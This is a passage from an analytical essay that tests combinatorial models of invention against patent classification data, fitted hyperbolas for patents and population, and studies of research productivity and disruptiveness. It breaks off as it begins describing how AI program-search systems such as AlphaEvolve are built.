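Solé and colleagues measure a technology's age by how much has been invented since, so technologies age faster when invention speeds up and stop ageing when it stops. This faster ageing prevents the explosion in the exponential version.

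Suppose instead that inventions lose a fixed share of their usefulness each year, m, whatever else people invent. Let U be the usable stock, and let pairs of usable inventions yield new ones at a rate of bU². New inventions add to U, and ageing reduces it:

dU/dt = bU² − mU

This is the same equation as for a society that loses tools, with a critical size of m/b. With b = 0.0001 and m = 2%, the critical size is again 200. A society with a usable stock of 150 would make only about 127 more inventions, however long it lasted. One with 250 would grow toward a singularity, because a loss of 2% a year hardly matters once the stock doubles within a few years.

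When ageing is exponential, the outcome depends on how age is measured. If it is measured by the number of later inventions, every society grows and none explodes, but if it is measured in years, small stocks dwindle and large ones explode.

Other forms of ageing in calendar time do not always produce a critical size. If an invention's usefulness falls as a power of its age in years, with an exponent of 0.5 or less, old inventions fade so slowly that pairs of them keep producing new ones, and a stock of any size eventually takes off. With a larger exponent, a small stock can stall because the oldest inventions contribute too little.

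The more realistic measure of age probably depends on why technologies become less useful. Transistors made vacuum tubes obsolete in most uses because they were better, and this kind of replacement happens faster when people invent more. But a craft can disappear because its last practitioner dies, and documents can decay, even if nobody invents anything. Ageing through replacement is probably more important for modern technology, which counts against an explosion, though loss of knowledge may matter more in a small society without writing.

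Ageing may also be slow. Jones cites research by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, which found that more than 80% of the technologies ever developed still appear in new American patents. This makes a short exponential memory unlikely, at least for broad types of technology. But a type of technology can remain in use long after most of the individual inventions within it are obsolete, so the figure doesn't show that γ is small.

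### Could the limits give way?

People who expect an explosion can reply that better search, more researchers and falling costs would relax these limits. Whether the limits shift or disappear depends on how large these improvements are and whether they continue.

Faster search alone achieves little. If researchers have to test recipes one by one, searching a million times faster lets them cover only 20 more ingredients, because 2^20 is about a million. With 266 ideas, there are about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can search better by learning from related recipes, but Jones's model doesn't allow this because it treats every recipe as an independent draw. Arthur and Polak's program found an adder among an astronomical number of circuits by building on partial successes. Bardhi and Callander, in *Recombinant Search*, model researchers who learn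 about untried ideas from earlier results. They find that predicting how a novel idea will turn out generally requires considering all previously explored ideas, although this is easier when research builds closely on existing work. AI may be able to use far more earlier results than people can.

More researchers would help in all of these models. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, mentions the many talented people who never became researchers because China and India were underdeveloped or because they were women who faced barriers. In his model, removing these obstacles would raise growth only for a time, because the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. He also warns that American growth could slow, because rising education and research intensity have kept it above its long-run rate for over 50 years.

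The outcome changes if machines do the research, because output could then buy research effort directly and R would grow with productivity. In Jones's equation, productivity is proportional to N with an exponential tail and to √N with a normal one, so dN/dt is proportional to N^(λ+φ) or N^(λ/2+φ). N becomes infinite in a finite time if the exponent is above 1. With λ = 1, this happens for any positive φ if the tail is exponential, but only for φ above 0.5 if it is normal. With a lognormal or Pareto tail, it happens for any φ, since productivity then rises faster than any power of N. This is probably the best argument that an explosion is possible, because it works even in a model designed to produce steady growth.

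Falling costs have a similar effect in Weitzman's model. A one-time fall in the cost of testing raises the growth rate once. If the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, growth keeps accelerating but does not become infinite in finite time. Such a singularity requires growth in the stock of ideas to lower the cost. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* mentions evidence that innovation is getting harder, which suggests that the cost of an idea has so far been rising.

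Better libraries and databases could also slow the ageing of inventions. If γ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in the power-law model, the boundary would fall from 2.5 ingredients to about 1.7, so combining inventions in pairs would lead to a singularity. In the exponential model, making inventions last ten times as long raises the long-run rate of invention a hundredfold, but growth still becomes linear.

### What would have to be measured

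The most useful measurement would be how much the cost of a useful idea changes each time the stock of ideas doubles. Researchers could estimate this in fields with good records of spending and results. They would have to hold the value of an idea constant, since a rising cost per patent means little if patents are becoming more valuable or firms are patenting less of what they invent.

Estimating how thin the tail is would require data on the productivity of ordinary and failed combinations, as well as successful ones. Fields in which people test candidates systematically, such as plant breeding or drug screening, could provide these data. Even there, thousands of results may not be enough to distinguish a normal tail from a lognormal one with a small spread, although the two have very different consequences far out in the tail. Data on how many candidates researchers consider and reject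 before testing one would also help show whether sorting takes as little effort as Jones assumes.

The main question about ageing is whether technologies lose their usefulness as later inventions accumulate or as years pass. Suppose one field produces 100 inventions a year and another produces 1,000. In the first, an invention loses half its usefulness as an ingredient in ten years, by which time 1,000 others have followed it. In the second, the same loss should take one year if ageing depends on the number of later inventions, but ten if it depends on time. Researchers could use patent citations to make this comparison, but citations are an imperfect measure of use, since inventors and examiners may cite recent patents simply because they are easier to find.

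## Whether patents show that invention is recombination

Like citations, a patent's classification codes give evidence of what the invention builds on. Examiners give each patent one or more codes, which help them find earlier inventions when they check whether a later one is new. If each code stands for a technology, a patent's codes roughly list the technologies it combines, and researchers can count how often inventors combine technologies in new ways.

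### What the codes record

Until 2013, the US patent office classified patents using 474 main classes, divided into about 161,000 codes. In the code 505/160, for example, 505 is the class for superconductors, and 160 covers their use in measuring or testing at temperatures above 30 kelvin. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of patent 4,237,224, for the recombinant DNA technique that made it possible to copy foreign genes in bacteria. The patent has 24 codes, 20 of them from one class.

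The codes describe only what was new about an invention, so they leave out ingredients that everyone took for granted. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent, for instance, covers a method of controlling a flying machine, not the whole machine. So its codes are unlikely to show the glider and the engine that, according to Koppl and colleagues, made up the airplane.

### Two centuries of combinations

Youn and colleagues used US patents from 1790 to 2010, 77% of which have at least two codes. They counted a code as new when it first appeared on a patent, and a combination as new if no earlier patent had exactly the same set of codes. Suppose the first patent has code A, the second A and B, the third A and B again, the fourth C, D and E, and the fifth only E. These five patents contain five codes and four combinations, because only the third repeats an earlier set. (A single code counts as a combination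 too.)

The numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, but the number of combinations kept growing about as fast as the number of patents. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination and about 40% reused an old one. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now consists almost entirely of combining existing technologies.

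Inventors don't combine technologies at random. A few sets of patent codes appear again and again, while most are rare. Random choices would almost never produce the same set twice, because the codes form about 13 billion pairs and far more sets of three or more. This suggests that inventors search only a small part of the possible combinations, as the economists who doubt an explosion assume.

But the 40% overstates how often inventors return to an old combination. About 23% of the roughly eight million patents granted by 2010 have a single code. Since there are only 161,000 codes, nearly all of these patents must repeat a code that an earlier patent already had on its own. Single-code patents therefore account for about 21 of the 40 percentage points. Among patents with two or more codes, about three-quarters introduce a new combination.

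The share of patents with new combinations may also have stayed near 60% because opposing changes cancelled out. In the nineteenth century nearly half of patents had a single code, compared with about 12% now. A patent with many codes is likely to have a set that no other patent has, even if the invention is routine, so the share of new combinations should have risen. It may have stayed level because inventors now keep closer to familiar combinations, or because there are more old combinations to repeat. Youn and colleagues suggest that the constant ratio could mean inventors balance exploring and refining almost optimally, but the ratio could also be constant without being close to optimal.

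The 60% also depends on how finely the codes divide technology. The 474 main classes form only about 112,000 pairs, so inventors would have used most of the sensible ones long ago, and a count by class would find few new pairs today. At the other extreme, if every invention had its own code, none would count as a combination. The large share of patents with several codes therefore partly reflects how the codes are defined, just as nearly every sentence combines several words whether or not it expresses a new idea.

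*That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy* (2021) compares several classification schemes on historical patents and finds that statistical results depend on the choice of scheme. However, in *Sources of inventive novelty*, Lobo and Strumsky (2019) compared the old American codes with the finer system that replaced them in 2013, and under both they found that most patents combine or refine existing technologies and very few contain a technology that is new to the patent record.

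### Is recombination losing ground?

In *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, Strumsky and Lobo (2015) divide patents into four groups. Some contain only new codes, some combine new codes with old ones, some combine old codes for the first time, and the rest are refinements, which reuse existing combinations. Patents with only new codes are rare. Refinements have steadily become more common and recently overtook recombination as the source of most new inventions.

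This seems to contradict the steady 60%, although Strumsky and Lobo also co-authored that study. The two studies probably count differently. If earlier patents have combined A with B, B with C, and A with C, a patent with all three codes has a new set but no new pair. Youn and colleagues would count it as a new combination, while under a stricter count it would be a refinement. As patents acquire more codes, such cases should become more common and the two measures should diverge. *Sources of inventive novelty* reports yet another pattern, in which other kinds of invention have kept pace with refinements. The patent record can therefore support both the claim that recombination is steady and the claim that it is declining.

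Youn and colleagues also report how far apart the combined technologies are. Some patents with several codes draw them all from one main class. The recombinant DNA patent doesn't, since four of its codes come from outside its main class. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes stayed within one main class. This share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970 and is back at about half. The recent rise suggests that inventors increasingly combine closely related technologies, though examiners may also have become more likely to add several similar codes.

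### Codes that change after the fact

When the patent office creates a code, examiners add it to every older patent that fits. This keeps the system consistent but also backdates technologies. If the office created a code for a type of battery in 1990 and one patent from 1885 fit it, the code would count as an ingredient that became available in 1885.

Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, show that when old patents are sorted into today's main classes, most classes first appear in the nineteenth century and few appear after that, much like the codes Youn and colleagues counted. But the patent office's archives show that it added about two and a half classes a year at a fairly steady pace. Every class in use in 2015 dates from after 1899. Of the patents granted in 1976, 40% have since moved to a different main class.

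The slowdown in new codes after 1870 may therefore come largely from backdating. Recent technologies may also lack codes because examiners have little reason to create one until they have many patents to sort. Lafond and Kim studied classes, not the finer codes, so they haven't proved this, but examiners revise both in much the same way.

The number of classes also depends on how the patent office divides its work. In 1868 it rose from 22 to 36. The commissioner of patents explained that inventors had become so active in fields such as paper and sewing machines that he had to split classes to spread the work among examiners. A new class can therefore mean that an old technology has become popular with inventors.

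These revisions also weaken the evidence that ingredients age slowly. Youn and colleagues found that older codes are used about as often as newer ones, and that 89% of all codes appear on patents filed since 2000. Jones cites a similar figure. Citations, by contrast, favour recent patents. But the patent office abolishes and merges categories as well as adding them, so some ingredients that fell out of use have probably dropped out of the count of codes.

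### Do unusual combinations matter more?

In *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2015) measured how surprising each pair of technologies is, to find out whether unusual combinations have more influence. In their simplest example, 20 of 41 patents have code A and 16 have code B. If examiners assigned codes at random, the two would appear together on about 7.8 patents (20 × 16/41). They actually appear together on one, 4.3 standard deviations below that number, so the pair is very unusual.

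For real patents, Kim and colleagues had to use broader categories than the codes. If two codes each appear on 100 of eight million patents, the expected number of patents with both is about 0.001. Even one patent with both codes far exceeds that number, so a completely new pair looks highly conventional. Whether a combination counts as unusual can thus depend on how broad the categories are.

Kim and colleagues called a patent a hit if it was among the 5% with the most citations within five years. Patents that mostly combined familiar pairs but included one unusual pair were hits most often, and patents made up of unusual pairs were hits least often. The best group had a hit rate of almost 9%, but it contained only about one patent in a thousand, and they chose its boundaries to make the rate as high as possible. The same general pattern appeared with ordinary boundaries, so it is probably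 real, though the advantage may be smaller.

The low score of thoroughly unusual patents may partly reflect the five-year limit. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites findings that novel scientific papers are less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. It also describes a 2001 study by Lee Fleming, which found that patents with unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average but that their citation counts varied more. In a model like Jones's, where society uses only the best recipe, this greater variation could be worth more than a higher average.

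Other evidence is less favourable to recombination. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili's analysis of the text of 2,384 nanotechnology patents. Patents that started new topics came more often from searching within one field than from combining distant ones. In a separate study of 230,000 physics papers, two common measures of novel combination were closely related to how interdisciplinary a paper was, but not to whether it won a Nobel Prize. Combining distant fields may help produce unusual work without being an especially good way to produce breakthroughs.

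Researchers can use a patent's text to look for novelty without relying on the examiners' codes. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) describes one approach, which counts new words and phrases in the title, abstract and claims. But this count may include fashionable new names for old ideas and miss new ideas that are at first described in old words.

### Which combinations come next

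Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, used the wording of patents to predict which codes would appear together for the first time. They trained a language model to represent each code from the text of its patents. Two codes are close if their patents are worded similarly, even if no patent carries both. In 2006, pairs that would first appear together in 2023 were already more similar on average than random pairs, and their average similarity kept rising until they combined.

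This supports the idea of an adjacent possible, since new combinations come mostly from technologies that are already near each other. However, the early signal is weaker evidence of convergence than the later rise, because two technologies in related fields can use similar language for decades without anyone getting closer to combining them.

In their main test, Fenoaltea and colleagues used patents from 2006 to 2010 to rank pairs that had never combined. They counted a pair as a success if it later combined much more often than chance would predict. A randomly chosen success ranked above a randomly chosen other pair about 94% of the time. But only one pair in 20,000 was a success, so on average over a thousand other pairs ranked above each success. The model narrows the search a great deal, but inventors would still have far too many candidates to test.

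### Fields that feed one another

In random catalytic sets, existing goods help to produce new ones, but nobody has mapped the real links. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) tried to infer links between 121 broad patent fields from where firms patented between 1980 and 2011, using data on about 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They counted a region as strong in a field if the field made up a larger share of the region's patents than of patents worldwide. They then drew a link from one field to another if regions strong in the first were strong in the second a year later significantly more often than in 1,000 randomised versions of the data.

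In their simplest model, the activity in each field grows at a rate proportional to the activity in the fields that feed it. If chemistry feeds electronics and gets nothing back, chemistry stays constant and electronics grows by the same amount each year. If electronics also feeds chemistry, both grow exponentially. Fields in such loops form the core of an autocatalytic set. The rest of the set consists of fields that the core feeds but that don't feed back into it.

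In 1980, almost all the fields in this set were in chemistry and metallurgy. The set grew to include about half of all fields, most of them in the core, and by the end of the period it included every field of electricity. Its share of patents rose from around 10% in the early 1980s to almost 80%. At the start, the average field in the set had about twice as many patents as the average field outside it, and by 2011 it had ten times as many.

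The links are weak evidence that fields grow because they help one another, though Napolitano and colleagues take this finding as a strong sign that they do. A region's strengths change little in a single year. If chemical and plastics firms have been in the same towns for decades, regions strong in either field one year will be strong in the other the next. This can produce links in both directions, and so a closed loop, even if neither field helps the other.

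The difference in patenting might also have the opposite effect. Fields with many patents give clearer data, so significant links to them are easier to find. The records also become denser over time, which could make the set appear to grow. Even if every link is real, the model predicts exponential growth and no singularity. The set already existed in 1980, so the data don't show what happened when the first loop closed, which is where the model would place a threshold.

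### Does a larger stock speed up invention?

Even the models with steady growth assume that inventors combine existing technologies. To support a takeoff, patents would have to show that inventors find more new combinations as the stock of technologies grows, and that having more inventors or more money doesn't fully explain the increase.

The constant 60% can't show this, because each patent, like each draw in Tria and colleagues' urn model, adds at most one novelty. The share could be 60% if the patent office granted 10,000 patents every year, if the number doubled every decade, or if it were growing toward a singularity.

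It is more useful to compare new combinations with the stock of codes. Youn and colleagues counted about 150,000 codes in the late nineteenth century and 161,000 in 2010. This 7% increase allows 15% more pairs and about a third more sets of four. The yearly number of patents rose roughly tenfold, and the number of new combinations rose with it, so growth in the stock of codes can hardly explain the increase.

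Counting from the archives gives a different answer. At two and a half new classes a year, the number of main classes would have grown from about 200 in 1900 to 474. The number of possible pairs would have risen nearly sixfold and the number of triples more than thirteenfold, which is in the same range as the rise in patents. So a growing stock of ingredients could explain the rise if we count ingredients as examiners saw them then, but not if we count them as examiners see them now. Even the count from the time doesn't show that the growing stock caused the rise, because research spending and the number of inventors grew as well.

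Combinations themselves arguably count as ingredients too. Once biologists had the recombinant DNA technique, they could use it as a single tool, however many codes its patent has. Such reuse is central to Arthur's theory, but patent codes mostly don't record it, because a combination gets its own code only if examiners create one. If the toolbase is the stock of all combinations so far, it has grown in proportion to the number of patents. Testing whether a larger toolbase makes invention easier would require knowing how many new combinations each inventor produces. If the number of inventors has grown as fast as the number of patents, the average inventor produces no more than before, despite a much larger stock.

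More recent data don't yet settle the matter. Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, collected 201,710 new pairs of codes from American patents between 2002 and 2022. About half date from the first three years, and only 67 from 2021. They included only pairs that inventors went on to use at least 20 more times, and recent pairs have had little time for that, so the drop doesn't establish a collapse in recombination. Some of the early pairs may not have been new, since a pair from the 1990s could look new in data that start in 2002.

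Patents also leave out many of the ingredients of invention. Programmers share a great deal of software without patenting it, and scientists publish discoveries that no one can patent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that by ignoring academic papers they may have missed how science guides inventors towards promising combinations. If so, a field can speed up because of a discovery that has no patent classification code, and patent data would make it look as if inventors had become better at combining what they already had.

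## Whether innovation records show a singularity or threshold

If invention were heading for a singularity, a hyperbola fitted to the total number of inventions would give its date. Researchers have published such dates for US patents (2027) and world population (13 November 2026). Both dates are now so close that recent growth shows how accurate the forecasts were.

### The patent singularity of 2027

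In a 2014 preprint of their paper on ageing technologies, Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the running total of US patents, N. They assumed that dN/dt = μN^(1+z), where z = 0 means exponential growth and z = 1 means that every pair of inventions is equally likely to produce a new one. If z is above 0, the solution is:

N(t) = Γ/(t_s − t)^η, with η = 1/z

Here t_s is the date of the singularity and Γ is a constant. If we know t_s, plotting ln N against ln(t_s − t) gives a straight line, which makes Γ and η easy to estimate. Solé and colleagues therefore estimated Γ and η with t_s fixed at different years and compared the fits. The best fit was for 2027, with η = 0.87 ± 0.09. This makes dN/dt proportional to about N^2.15, close to the N² that pairs would produce. The margin of error applies to η with t_s held at 2027, and they give none for the year itself.

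They also plotted dN/dt against N and found three periods. During the Industrial Revolution, dN/dt rose in proportion to N, so growth was exponential. From then until the 1990s, a period that included two world wars and the Great Depression, it rose only roughly as N^0.5. From 1990 to 2010, it rose roughly as N². They estimated this last exponent from data going back to 1980 because a policy change at the patent office had temporarily reduced the number of patents.

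The preprint's text and captions differ on the start of the fitted data (after 1980 in the text, after 1950 in the captions), the margin of error (0.09 in the text, 0.06 in the captions) and the last exponent (2 in the text, 3/2 in the captions). The exponent matters most. A hyperbola through two patent counts reaches infinity in about 2046 if the exponent is 2, and in about 2094 if it is 3/2. The counts are 4.18 million numbered patents at the start of 1980, from FindLaw's *Issue Year and Patent Numbers Since 1836*, and 8 million in August 2011, from Patent Librarian.

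Even with η = 0.87, the same two points give a date of about 2040. The published curve requires the running total of patents to grow 2.6-fold between 1980 and August 2011, whereas it grew 1.9-fold. Solé and colleagues may have counted patents differently, but the curve fit the running total poorly even before anyone tested its forecast.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) left both the 2027 fit and the three exponents out of the peer-reviewed version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, and wrote that their model was not meant to reproduce the patent series.

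### Patents since 2010

The fitted data end in 2010, so later grants are a fair test of the published hyperbola. The table compares the running total's growth with the growth the hyperbola requires, assuming the singularity falls on 1 January 2027. The grants are for utility patents, which cover how things work. The counts come from National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents, Follow-Up Re* for 2012, Patent Librarian (2017) for 2016, IFI CLAIMS's *2020 Trends & Insights* for 2020, and Crouch's *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (2025) for the last two years.

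| Year | Patents granted | Growth of the total | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 253,155 | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 2016 | 303,051 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 2020 | 352,013 | 3.3% | 14% |
| 2024 | 325,600 | 2.7% | 42% |
| 2025 | 325,800 | 2.7% | 83% |

The hyperbola implies about 10 million new patents in 2025, roughly thirty times the actual number. Starting from 8 million patents in August 2011, it would have reached about 86 million by the end of 2025. Actual patent numbers had reached only about 12.5 million by then (Patexia lists number 12,513,970 among the patents issued on 30 December 2025).

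Growth has also stopped accelerating. Yearly grants were slightly lower in 2020 than in 2019, and Crouch describes a plateau since 2021. If growth were hyperbolic, each million patents would take less time than the last, but Harness IP's *Another Milestone* counts 1,057 days from patent number 10 million to 11 million and 1,120 days from there to 12 million. New applications fell by 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to IFI CLAIMS (2026). Counts that include design patents, which protect only how a product looks, look a little better, but StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO (Patent)* still shows fewer in 2025 (378,766) than in 2019 (392,617).

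The number of patents granted depends on how many applications examiners can process, so the plateau doesn't show that people are inventing less. For the same reason, the earlier rise, which was the evidence for a singularity, doesn't show that they were inventing more.

### Doomsday in November 2026

In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years, up to 1958:

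Population = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population should grow faster. It estimated that population would become infinite at 2026.87. The exact day came from the .87 and was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Koppl and colleagues think the approximate date was nonetheless meant seriously.

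Bellina and colleagues derive a similar curve by treating reproduction as an interaction between pairs, which makes births proportional to the square of the population. This account of reproduction is implausible, because it implies that people in a population ten times as large would each have ten times as many children. The argument from cooperation is better, since technology could plausibly have raised the number of people the land could feed.

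The next table compares the formula with estimates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Growth rates are averages over each decade, and population figures are for the end of the decade.

| Decade | Growth required | Actual growth | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
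| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1990s | 3.2% | 1.5% | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2000s | 4.7% | 1.3% | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2010s | 9.3% | 1.2% | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula predicted population well for a while, and in the 1960s population grew even faster than predicted. Growth fell below the predicted rate during the 1970s, but population stayed above the predicted level until the early 1990s because of its earlier lead. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast still held more than a decade after growth had fallen below the predicted rate.

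The formula gives about 480 billion people for the middle of 2026. The United Nations projected about 8.3 billion for that date, growth of less than 1% a year, and a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### Why the fitted date keeps moving

Bellina and colleagues repeat a warning from the 1960 paper that the fitted date of the singularity depends heavily on the last observation. Using data up to their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead and Napoleon one about 30 years ahead.

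Patents show the same problem. The simplest hyperbola, with η = 1, passes through any two points of a rising series. If the total is N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, the singularity comes at:

t_s = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × N₁/(N₂ − N₁)

Using the patent numbers from FindLaw up to 1980, and those from USPTO's *Milestones in U.S. patenting* and Patexia for later dates, the formula gives:

| Period | Date of the singularity |
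|---|---|
| 1870 to 1900 | 1905 |
| 1900 to 1930 | 1947 |
| 1950 to 1980 | 2024 |
| 1980 to June 2018 | 2046 |
| May 2021 to December 2025 | 2060 |

The formula gives a date for any rising series, even one that has no singularity. For a stock that grows at a steady 2% a year, it puts the singularity about 37 years after the last observation, whichever 30 years of data one uses.

A good fit over a long period can also mislead, because a curve with no singularity may fit as well. The hyperbola that ends in 2046 stays within 1% of the running total of patents in 1980, 1990, 1999, 2011, 2015 and 2018. An exponential model also stays within 1% on all those dates. It starts with the 4.18 million patents that existed at the start of 1980 and adds new ones at a rate that begins at 52,000 a year and grows exponentially by 4.8% a year.

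The second curve, which is exponential, has no singularity. The total accelerates because new grants are growing faster than the old stock was, but its growth rate never exceeds 4.8%. The hyperbola gives about 46 million patents by 2040, and the exponential curve gives about 22 million. They give 13.8 and 13.0 million, respectively, for the end of 2025, both above the actual 12.5 million.

Short series make the problem worse, and most AI benchmark series cover only a few years. If a singularity is 50 years away, the growth rate of a simple hyperbola rises only from 2% to 2.5% over the next ten years, and a single exponential can match the curve to within about 0.6%. Over 25 years the growth rate doubles, and a single exponential is off by up to 6%. But two exponentials with a break halfway stay within about 2% of the hyperbola, and many historical records contain larger errors.

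Fitting a curve to a running total of patents makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each total includes the patents from all earlier years. If the patent office grants 50,000 extra patents in one year, every later total is 50,000 higher. The totals are therefore not independent, and the usual formulas give margins of error that are too small. It would be better to fit the curves to yearly counts, leaving out the last few years, and then check which curve best predicts those years.

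The choice of period may also explain why Bellina and colleagues describe the same record as exponential. They fit an exponential curve from 1900 onwards, while Solé and colleagues fit a hyperbola to the later part. The total grew by about 3.3% a year from 1900 to 1930, 1.8% from 1930 to 1980 and 2.3% from 1980 to 2018, so a single exponential describes it only roughly.

Bellina and colleagues explain the exponential growth with a version of the TAP equation in which patents combine technology codes. If the number of codes grows by a constant amount each year, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The model takes the growth in codes as given. New patents don't add codes, so the model has no singularity because it lacks the feedback that would cause one.

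They also repeat two hyperbolas that Andrey Korotayev had earlier fitted to lists of great events in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, with singularities in 2029 and 2027. One list has 27 events, from the first stars to the internet. This is much weaker evidence than patents, because people choose the events and remember recent ones better. If someone picks about as many events from the last 100 years as from the 900 years before that, and as many again from the 9,000 years before that, and so on, the rate of events will be inversely proportional to the time before the present. That is a hyperbola with its singularity close to the date of the list. A scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would probably have found a singularity near 1500.

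### What a failed date rules out

The published hyperbolas for patents and population assume constant parameters, and both have been refuted because growth fell far below what they require, in patents since 2010 and in population since the 1970s. This doesn't refute every model in which growth is hyperbolic for a time. In the model with exponential ageing, for instance, fitting a hyperbola to the early years would give a singularity date that the model rules out.

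A singularity's failure to arrive on the predicted date doesn't refute models with a critical size either. These models predict that small stocks of technologies dwindle and larger ones grow, which can be true even if limited resources later slow the growth. A running total of patents can't test this prediction because it never falls, even if a country forgets half of what it has patented.

If supporters of a combinatorial model explain a failed singularity date by saying that the parameters changed, they can't count an earlier good fit as strong evidence for the model. To test the model, they would have to say in advance which change would slow growth, and then measure that change separately.

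### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

A more direct test is whether researchers achieve more as the stock of ideas grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

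A well-known example of falling research productivity is chip development under Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth of about 35% a year stayed roughly constant, but by the 2010s sustaining it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. It fell by about 3.5% a year for new drugs and by around 5% a year for the yields of several crops. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41, or 5% a year.

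These figures don't necessarily mean that each researcher finds fewer ideas. If a researcher always adds ten ideas a year, the percentage gain halves when the stock doubles, and so does research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. To allow for this, we can use their equation for growth, in which A is the level of technology and R the number of researchers:

(dA/dt)/A = αR × A^(−β)

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for transistors and about 3 for the whole economy. Multiplying both sides of their growth equation by A, the level of technology, shows that each researcher's absolute contribution is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises with A for transistors and falls for the economy as a whole. With a constant number of researchers, a singularity requires β to be below zero, which means that research productivity rises as technology improves. The large declines in research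 productivity are therefore evidence against an explosion driven by the stock of ideas alone, but they don't rule out one in which the number of researchers grows fast enough.

Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed American firms' research and patenting over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had increased. The link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If they are right, the economy-wide slowdown may have causes outside research.

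Their results are a weaker challenge to the findings on transistors and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself. Patents per researcher can also rise because firms patent more of what they invent, or split one invention into several patents. But economic growth depends on much besides ideas, so dividing it by the number of researchers is a crude measure of how hard ideas are to find.

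### Whether new work has become less disruptive

A larger number of inventions could also hide a decline in how much each one changes. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their index for each work is the average score of the later papers that cite the work or its references. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the work but none of the work's references, which suggests that the work has replaced what came before. It scores −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references.

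The average disruptiveness of papers, measured over the five years after publication, fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. For patents, it fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell largely because the number of less disruptive works grew. A constant number of breakthroughs a year would mean linear growth, which counts against both an explosion and the idea that breakthroughs are dying out.

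Longer reference lists can lower the index even if the work is no less original. Suppose that each paper citing a work has a 3% chance of also citing any given one of the work's references. If the work has 10 references, about 74% of the papers citing it will cite none of them. If it has 40, only about 30% will. Leaving aside papers that cite only the references, the index would fall from about +0.5 to −0.4.

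Missing data can have a similar effect. Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a work with no recorded references gets the highest possible score once someone cites it. Many of these works do have references, but the database lacks them. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to the falling share of works with no recorded references. For patents, Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder (2024) found that leaving out citations to patents from before 1976 had made early patents in the sample look too disruptive, and that correcting this removed much of the decline.

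In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline was statistically significant even when they used their critics' data and left out works without references. They also noted that the critics' database has nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline, but with millions of papers even a small decline is statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more than its statistical significance.

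Even a large decline would be hard to read as evidence that recombination is failing. An invention that combines two existing technologies will often be cited together with them, because people keep using all three. The index would then classify it as consolidating old work, even if it made many further inventions possible.

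## Whether AI methods grow by recombination

AI's toolbase is everything developers can use to build a new AI system: architectures (the designs of neural networks), training methods, data sets, software and trained models. A trained model is a finished product, but developers can also train it further, use its answers as training data for another model, or build it into a larger program. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, but if a company sells only its model's answers, customers can build on the model but can't change it.

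A count of this toolbase can come out at about a hundred or nearly two million, depending on which of these things it includes.

### What went into one kind of system

Program-search systems use a language model to write and improve computer programs. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which scores each candidate. The system draws programs from a database, asks a language model to change them, scores the results and adds the best ones to the database. Then it repeats the cycle. Most of its main ingredients are older:

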